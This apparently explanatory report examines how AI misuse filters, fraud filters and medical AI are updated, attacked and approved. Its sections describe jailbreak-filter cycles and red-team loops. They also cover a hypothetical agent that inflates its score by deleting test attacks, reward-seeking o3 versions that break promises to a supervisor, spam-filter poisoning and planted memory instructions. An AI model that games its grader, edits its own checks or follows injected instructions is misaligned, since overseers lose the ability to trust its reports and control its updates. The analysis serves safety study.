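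According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested both the old and new filters. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a nineteen-day absence.

An attacker would probably have gained little in the meantime. According to Anthropic, weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. A government order affected the pace of this cycle more than the opponents did. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. The new filter wrongly flagged more routine programming requests.

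Anthropic had expected errors of this kind. As a safety margin, it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless and passes them to a weaker model instead of refusing them. At launch, this margin covered almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter.

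In August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the filter's constitution to spell out which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained filter sent biology questions to the weaker model about 85% less often. Opponents had not prompted this respecification, and no automatic refit could have produced it, because the definition of a forbidden request had changed.

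Anthropic also loosened its cybersecurity filter. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that from September some users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. The founder of one company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Developers therefore face commercial pressure to loosen misuse filters, while attacks give them reason to tighten them.

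### Who sets the objective and who can stop the loop

As of 2026, AI models write attacks, grade the results, produce variants and generate training data. They probably also write much of the software that connects these steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

People still decide what counts as a failure, because staff write the constitution and choose how many harmless requests the filter may block. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Under the proposal, a jailbreak is more severe if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, works for many tasks, takes little skill to use and is easy to find. Anthropic says it would immediately begin deploying preliminary protections against the worst class. This is the kind of advance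 approval Drexler recommends, although someone must first confirm how severe the jailbreak is.

The laboratory can stop the loop or withdraw the model, and the June order showed that a government can force it to. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This access helps them notice problems but does not give them the power to halt anything.

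### Three loops and the marks of a strong agent

Whether a loop like this is an agent in the strong sense depends on the four marks set out earlier. The table applies them to a loop that refits a misuse filter every night, an automated red team like OpenAI's, and a loop in which an AI agent proposes changes to the safeguards, writes the code and tests it.

| Mark | Nightly filter refit | Automated red team | Agent that changes the safeguards |
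|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Changes the filter's parameters | Writes attacks and tries them in a simulator | Edits code, starts training runs, runs tests |
| Planning horizon | Fits the cases confirmed so far | Plans and revises one attack at a time | Could plan across many versions |
| Freedom to change its objective | None, since staff write the rules | None, since developers define success | Could weaken the tests that judge its work |
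| Behaviour when someone tries to stop it | Stays off | Stays off, if the simulator contains it | Depends on its permissions and training |

The nightly refit, like the bank's scheduled refit, is an agent only in the weak sense.

The red team is more capable. OpenAI's Atlas attacker can devise attacks that lead a browser agent through tens or hundreds of steps, so it plans. In Drexler's model it is still a service as long as its search stays in a simulator, so it is very important that the simulator is secure. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were in a different kind of test, but the break-in shows that a developer can be wrong about what a test environment contains.

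No laboratory appears to have published an account of the third loop running from end to end, although its parts exist. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out red-team research and find weaknesses in other agents already in use. It also points out that defences that judge only outcomes detect that an agent failed but not which condition made the failure possible, so the repair relies on general screening. The best reason to build an AI agent that could diagnose the cause and rewrite the safeguard is that it would speed up redesigns, which are slow because they need engineers.

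The feature to watch in such a loop is the agent's freedom to change the objective. Suppose that a laboratory judges its agent by the share of 1,000 test attacks that the filter blocks, and that the filter blocks 900. The agent could improve the filter, but it could also delete 91 of the 100 attacks that get through, calling them duplicates, and raise the score from 90% to 99% with the filter unchanged. An agent with permission to edit the test set could do this without intending to deceive anyone, since training on scores can teach a system to seek the score itself. The laboratory can prevent this particular trick by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them. With that limit, a fixed budget, and staff who decide on releases, even the third loop could remain a bounded service.

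### Withholding a model until its filter is ready

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse filters. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

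The six weeks in Johnson's headline refer to a separate decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The main reasons were to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. The release pause has no set end date and depends on the filters reaching a standard.

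The loop had fallen behind even though Anthropic reported no new tactics by its opponents. A stronger model makes every miss more harmful, so a filter that was good enough for the last model may not be good enough for the next. The same would happen at the bank if higher payment limits raised attempted fraud from £1 million a week to £10 million. If its filter still missed 5%, the bank would lose £500,000 a week instead of £50,000. Defenders therefore have some control over how quickly their filters must improve, because they can delay changes to their own products.

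That option weakens Gwern's argument that competition pushes people out of the process, because here people stopped a profitable release to let a safeguard catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that much of the risk from AI depends on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong, and that responsible practices can spread because recruits and customers reward them. OpenAI made a similar choice in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this might have been the first time a leading laboratory committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

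But these decisions were voluntary, and companies can reverse them. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its controls, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to the same Axios report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Three months later it was holding new models back. The pause doesn't cover models Anthropic had already released, so opponents can keep testing their filters while the company works on better ones.

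## Services that keep learning after release

Anthropic's misuse filters and the invented bank's fraud filter both stay fixed between releases, so the service is easy to distinguish from the loop that updates it. Other systems change while in use. A spam filter that adjusts its word counts whenever its user deletes a message as spam does most of its own updating, and nobody tests the new version before it classifies the next message.

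### Four ways to change after release

Most of the systems described so far are refitted periodically. Online learning instead adjusts the parameters during use, after each example or small batch. An AI assistant with memory saves notes about its user and reads them in later conversations, which changes its answers without changing its parameters. A model can also write its own training data and then train on it.

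| Method | How the bank's filter could use it | Who used it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic refit | Staff release a new version every week | Banks, antivirus companies, and AI laboratories, which release their models in numbered versions |
| Online learning | The parameters shift with every confirmed theft | Recommendation and advertising systems, and spam filters that learn from one user |
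| Memory | The filter reads a growing file of notes on recent scams | AI assistants such as ChatGPT |
| Self-written training data | The filter invents payments like last night's thefts and trains on them | Laboratories, mostly to train a version before its release |

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a well-known example of the last method. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and trains on those notes. An outer process then asks the retrained model questions about the passage without showing it the text, and rewards the model for writing notes that lead to good answers. The share of correct answers rose from about 33% to 47%, but the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones. No leading developer appears to have released an assistant that rewrites its own parameters in this way for each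 user.

### When the best learner never stops

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual learning task as one where none of the best systems ever stops learning. The definition starts from a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis, such as all the rules that a network of a certain size could follow. One can describe any learner as switching between members of the basis as it gains experience. In the wording of *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), a learner stops learning if it eventually adopts one of these behaviours permanently.

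Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with ten versions, each with different walls and rewards. At every step there is a 0.1% chance that the version changes, so each lasts about 1,000 steps on average, and the learner gets no notice. They compared a learner that kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate with one whose adjustments shrank to zero. Over 250 runs, the learner that kept adjusting earned more reward.

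A bank is in a similar position if thieves always find a way around a fixed filter. As with the regret bounds, though, the endless learning can happen in a process that keeps releasing updated filters, each of which stays fixed after release.

Whether a task calls for endless learning depends on the basis, the set of behaviours a learner is compared with. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, any task that calls for continual learning under one basis fails to do so under another. For example, a frozen language model with a memory file never stops learning when compared with models that ignore the file, because each note can change its answers. But if the basis consists of models that read the file, it is one fixed behaviour among many, and its learning ended when developers froze it. Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because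 computing power and memory limit what designers can build.

Ordinary neural networks also struggle to keep learning indefinitely. Dohare and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that networks lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved plasticity by repeatedly resetting a few of the network's least-used units to random values.

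Also in 2024, Lyle and colleagues traced the loss to several independent causes and found that fixing only one is not always enough. Layer normalisation and weight decay, two standard techniques that keep a network's signals and parameters from growing too large, worked well together in their tests.

Lost plasticity matters less to a bank, which can train a fresh network whenever the old one stops improving. Continued training worked well in the Worldline payments study, but the study's 153 days were too few to show whether the network would have lost plasticity over several years.

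### A learner that changes its own data

In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues sort changing tasks by what changes and by what drives the change. When people react to a service, the service itself helps drive the change. A recommender can make clicks easier to predict by changing its users' views, as described earlier, or by causing some users to leave.

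*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake. Others let a learner raise its score in ways its designers did not intend. Designers can try to prevent this by making the learner myopic, so that it optimises only its current result. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests of whether that works.

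In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second lowers the average loss to about 1.25, because the worse prediction adds 0.25 but the first number no longer adds any loss. Myopic training counts only the extra 0.25, so the program should still predict zero.

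The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. In any single round, though, defecting gives a reward ½ higher than cooperating. A myopic learner should therefore defect, and the designers want it to, because defection shows that the learner is ignoring the future.

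### Adding an outer loop

Ordinary myopic learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly varies every learner's settings. They scored each learner only on its latest step, but learners in large populations often failed both tests. Failures were more common with larger populations (up to 1,000 learners) and shorter intervals.

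None of these learners had begun to plan. Some cooperated by chance, which improved their position in the next round, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. The training inside each learner didn't take later rounds into account, but selection among learners did, because each learner's score depended partly on how it had already changed its environment. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, the outer loop is the agent here.

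An outer loop that compares learners every ten steps favours whatever behaviour earned reward within those ten steps. To check this, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training caused failures even with one-step intervals. The researchers attribute these partly to a correlation between cooperation and good results, which arises because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too. Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward each action brings, can be misled by the same correlation without any outer loop. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a favourable start, including a false record of a bad result from defecting.

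The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners to different copies of the environment at every step, so a learner that improves its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner. Swapping cut failures to near the original level in both tests, and Q-learning no longer settled on cooperation in any run. But in the smallest populations, with ten learners and replacement at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

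### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article and the user clicks on something. That type of user then becomes more interested in the top article's topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. In 20 trials, an outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. The researchers ran 20 matching trials without the outer loop.

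With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Users typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop coincided with more change when accuracy was above 60% and less change when it was below, so only fairly accurate recommenders exploited the effect.

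Context swapping did not help here. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the site had diverged, so the best recommendations for one no longer suited another. The simulation is crude, and the researchers programmed its users to change, so it can't show how much real recommenders change people. But it shows that an outer loop can increase such changes while the measure of success stays the same.

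The bank could create the same pressure by running rival filters in different regions and copying the most accurate one each month. Suppose 80% of payments come from customers with regular habits and 20% from frequent travellers, and a filter classifies 99% of the regular customers' payments correctly and 90% of the travellers'. Its overall accuracy is 97.2%. If wrongly blocked payments drive away half of the travellers, accuracy rises to 98% although the filter is no better. The bank might then copy the filter that drove away the most travellers.

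### Learning to please the grader

Unlike these simple learners, large language models can form beliefs about how their training works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves like a model that cares about the developers' intentions, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

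The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in how often the two copies use a style shows whose preference the model follows. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to flatter.

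They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, but their response to other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

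| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

These versions were never products, o3 is now an old model, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Still, the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward. In a summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers warn that training may not remove the tendency. A model punished for bad behaviour may only learn more about what the grader rewards.

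Some models also reason about how training affects them. An October 2026 Apollo Research study reports in its title that the model GLM-5.3 "Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior". Krueger's learners shaped their future inputs without such reasoning.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait based on how strongly the trait correlates with success.

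Suppose that half of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader, and that 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the others. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success, 60% of the next round's answers will include such reasoning, whether or not the reasoning caused the success. When the researchers trained a small artificial policy, traits correlated with reward became more common, but a trait that appeared in none of the possible answers could not spread.

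Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If developers spread 10,000 training attempts evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment is practised in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it is practised in only ten. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 attempts either way.

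*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model, reaches a similar result. Reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can still take over if training is varied enough, and the rarer it is, the more variety it needs. However, variety also favours useful general skills such as careful reasoning, because they help on every task. The danger is greater where the grader can be fooled. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

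### What changing opponents might teach

None of these studies trained models against opponents who keep changing, so any conclusion about such training is an inference. Opponents who invent new tactics make training more varied, whether or not the developer wants it. The grader usually stays the same even as each tactic goes out of date.

Suppose the bank trains a language model to judge payments and rewards it when its verdicts match the complaints received within a month. Learning to spot gift-card thefts may help the model for a few weeks, but learning which victims complain helps it every month. The model could score well by protecting customers who check their statements and letting through thefts from those who don't. The bank's measured losses would stay level, so it would appear to have parity.

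The inference is uncertain because a real understanding of theft would also help every month, and the model might learn that instead. A small fraud classifier has no representation of its grader, so it can't seek reward in Højmark and colleagues' sense, but it could still learn the same pattern from the complaints. Random checks of payments would expose this, though Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered them impractical. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing the versions saved during training, which is easier with periodic refits than with a system that changes after every payment.

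### Attacks on the learning channel

A service that learns from its users can also learn from its opponents. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users soon coordinated to make it post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay would repeat a sentence on request, which produced some of the worst posts, so the case is weak evidence about how much it had learned. Still, Microsoft's tests before release could not cover what users would teach Tay afterwards.

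In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) studied a less visible attack on SpamBayes, a filter based on word statistics like Graham's. The attacker sends junk messages full of ordinary words. The user correctly marks them as spam, so the filter treats those words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless without accessing the software or falsifying any labels.

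One tested defence trains the spam filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on mail with known labels, and discards the message if including it does too much harm. A bank could run a similar check on each week's confirmed cases before retraining its fraud filter. A filter that learns from every payment has to run the check immediately or learn first and check later.

Memory needs similar protection even though the model's parameters never change. If an assistant saves an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page, the instruction can affect every later conversation that draws on that memory. Keeping each user's memory separate limits the damage to one person, but the assistant then can't use one customer's experience of a new scam to warn others.

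## Human approval of model updates

Checking new data before a filter learns from it protects only one step of the updating loop. Someone must also decide whether the new version should replace the old one. People can approve every release, or they can set limits in advance within which releases need no further approval. Drexler relies on limits set in advance for fast decisions, and the US Air Force decided beforehand which check can wait in an emergency. Both arrangements stop the loop from setting its own limits, but approving each release takes time that opponents can use.

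### What a week's wait costs

If the bank refits its hypothetical filter weekly and releases each version without waiting for approval, the filter blocks 95% of fraud at release and 90% just before the next release, an average of 92.5%. Suppose instead that a committee takes a week to approve each refit. Each new version then closes the gaps that the bank knew about a week earlier, but fraudsters have since moved another 5% of their attempts into new ones. The version therefore blocks 90% of fraud at release and 85% just before the next release, an average of 87.5%.

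| Wait for approval | Blocked share just after release | Average blocked share | Average weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92.5% | £75,000 |
| One day | 94.3% | 91.8% | £82,000 |
| One week | 90% | 87.5% | £125,000 |

Adding the approval wait L, in weeks, to the earlier formula gives an average of 95 − d(L + T/2), where d is the points lost per week and T is the number of weeks between refits. Cutting a day from the wait therefore helps twice as much as cutting a day from the interval between refits. A bank that refits daily but waits a week for approval averages 89.6%, which is worse than refitting weekly with a one-day wait.

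A one-day wait is realistic only if people have settled most of the questions beforehand. American regulators have developed a detailed way to do this for medical devices.

### Plans for changing medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, however, the manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

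The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalized in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The August 2025 version keeps all three.

1. A description of modifications lists each planned change in enough detail to test it. It states how often changes will happen and whether software or people will install them.
2. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks chosen in advance.
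3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The manufacturer must keep its test data separate from its training data, and the FDA prefers test data from different sites. The protocol should compare each new version with both the latest version and the original. The second comparison prevents a slow decline. If each version only had to come within two points of the last, performance could fall twenty points over ten updates. A manufacturer that can't resolve a failed test has to record the failure and leave the change out.

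The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices.

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps detection within a set margin | Predicting a patient's decline before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analyser | Use on more phones whose cameras meet a set minimum | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or by patients themselves |
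| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

Such a plan can easily cover refits and some redesigns, like adding a patient's age as an input. It mostly can't cover respecification, because planned changes must keep the device's intended use. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to change the plan itself, so a loop running under a plan can't widen its own limits. The FDA will consider plans under which software installs updates automatically, and suggests that manufacturers define the range of those updates.

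At least one manufacturer has used a plan to update a model, *Fibresolve*, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original, on test data from patients who were not in the training data.

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. They call this a possible missed opportunity, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, and say that the barriers remain unidentified. Use is growing in radiology, where 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans received clearance in 2025, according to *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans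 in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*.

*AEGIS* reports that AI medical devices on the market generally stay locked after authorisation. This is weak evidence about whether fraud filters need updates, because tumours don't adapt to evade detection software as fraudsters do. Scanners and patients do change, but a manufacturer still loses less by leaving a medical model unchanged.

### European and banking rules

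The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for systems it classes as high-risk. After a "substantial modification", the provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements, unless the provider defined and documented the change during the first assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, so a European provider has less guidance than an American one.

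When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it scheduled the high-risk rules to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that by up to a year. These rules probably wouldn't cover the invented bank's filter, because the Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

The Commission has also proposed adding change plans to the EU's separate law on medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change, and that plans would help only with changes that manufacturers can foresee. That limit would matter a great deal for redesigns but less for a fraud refit, where the bank has to foresee only its method of retraining, not the next fraud tactic.

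Bank supervisors focus on who checks a model. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to sort all their models into tiers by importance and complexity. It also expects people independent of the developers to validate them. A bank could sort updates to its models in the same way.

### The CrowdStrike failure

The security company CrowdStrike sent one kind of update by a faster route than the rest. On 19 July 2024, an update sent by that route crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

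CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows so that it can block attacks early. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updating it. New versions of the sensor, including its AI models, went through automated and manual tests, then a staged release to CrowdStrike's own staff, early adopters and finally everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rules for recognising suspicious behaviour skipped those stages because CrowdStrike designed them for responding quickly to new threats. The company treated these rules as configuration data instead of code, and relied on an automatic checker and the success of earlier releases.

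CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules of this type accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July a new rule required a particular value there. The checker was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, so it passed the rule. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

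CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. The rule was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by a day would probably have harmed customers little. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

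CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch, made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, and begun testing every new rule. It releases rules in stages, starting with a small test group and pausing to collect data before each wider release. Customers can decide when and where to install them.

The outage also shows a weakness in approving a range of changes. CrowdStrike had tested one example of the new type of rule in March and then trusted the others, although no test had used the last field. The FDA's approach guards against this better because every new version must itself pass the planned tests.

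Staged release works well for catching crashes, which show up within minutes. A bank could try a new filter on 1% of payments and learn within hours whether the filter was blocking honest customers. It would learn about missed thefts much more slowly, since it must wait for complaints.

### Different approval for different updates

The three depths of update suggest a scheme with three kinds of approval.

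| Update | Who approves it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Refit | Managers approve the limits and tests once, and software releases versions that pass | About a day |
| Redesign | Reviewers who did not build it | A week or more |
| Respecification | Senior managers, after taking advice from lawyers and regulators | As long as the decision needs |

Review is worth the delay if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. In the earlier example, one automatic version in fifty was faulty. Reviewing every refit for a week costs the bank £50,000 a time, so even if reviewers caught every fault, the review would be justified only if the average fault cost more than £2.5 million. The one-day route costs about £7,000 a time and is justified if the average fault costs more than about £360,000. A filter that missed an extra quarter of attempted fraud for a week would cost £250,000, less than either figure.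 The main reason to use the one-day route is therefore to guard against rarer and larger failures, such as a version that froze every customer's payments.

Redesigns are less frequent and riskier. Suppose a redesign would raise the blocked share by ten percentage points, so that each week of review costs £100,000 in fraud. If one redesign in five contained a fault that would cost £1 million, a week's review that caught every such fault would save £200,000 on average. Investigators could reduce fraud losses during the review by writing temporary rules.

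No such calculation can settle a respecification, because people disagree about what counts as harm, as they do over stopping a deceived customer's payment.

The scheme also needs someone outside the development team to classify the updates, because engineers under pressure have a reason to call a redesign a refit. Many small refits can add up to a large change, so the bank should compare each version with the one that managers originally approved.

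### Reviewers who approve everything

People who approve changes all day may stop examining them. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring programming teams, reported in 2025 that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more code changes than teams using it little, while review times rose by 91%. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its requests for permission, and warned that people pay less attention over time. These figures show that AI can produce changes faster than people can comfortably check them, as the maintainers of curl found with reports of software flaws. They don't show how many faults reviewers missed, and most of the approved requests may have been harmless.

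If reviewers catch only half of the faults, the average fault must cost £5 million, not £2.5 million, before a week's review of each refit is worthwhile. Sending reviewers only the redesigns and respecifications would give them more time for each. The bank could also test its reviewers by planting faulty versions among the real ones. If they caught 19 of 20, their approval would be good evidence that an update was sound, but if they caught only four, the bank would be paying for the delay and getting little protection.

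Automatic tests can also contain human mistakes. CrowdStrike's staff chose its test data by hand, including the entry that accepted any value in the last field. Rival AI reviewers like those Drexler recommends could look for such gaps.

### Opponents and competitors

Fraudsters could exploit an approved range if they learned what it was. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise a device's planned changes, testing methods and required performance, leaving out trade secrets. A similar summary for a fraud filter could show them that range. Suppose the bank's limits allow a refit to be deployed automatically only if it blocks at most one genuine payment in a thousand. Fraudsters could imitate honest customers so closely that any filter able to catch them would break the limit. The refit would then go to reviewers, which would give the fraudsters another week.

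The bank can show its exact limits to a regulator without making them public. It can also approve an emergency response in advance for cases outside those limits, such as holding suspicious payments for a few hours. Fraudsters might still work out the limits by trial and error, and secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder. Even in radiology, where nobody is trying to evade the software, the public summaries of change plans did not describe continuous monitoring or state the level of drift that would trigger retraining.

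Competition is a harder problem because a bank that reviews every refit for a week loses £50,000 a week more than a rival that releases at once, and fraudsters have reason to concentrate on the slower bank. Gwern would expect this pressure to lead banks to remove the reviewers. If a bank limits long reviews to the riskiest updates, the extra loss on routine refits falls to about £7,000, which it can more easily afford.

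Rules that apply to every competitor can remove the remaining advantage. In the United States, a medical device generally becomes illegal to sell if its manufacturer departs from the authorised plan, and the FDA can have it seized. Such a rule restrains competitors only if the regulator can find out what they released and when. It does not slow criminals, who can change tactics without approval.
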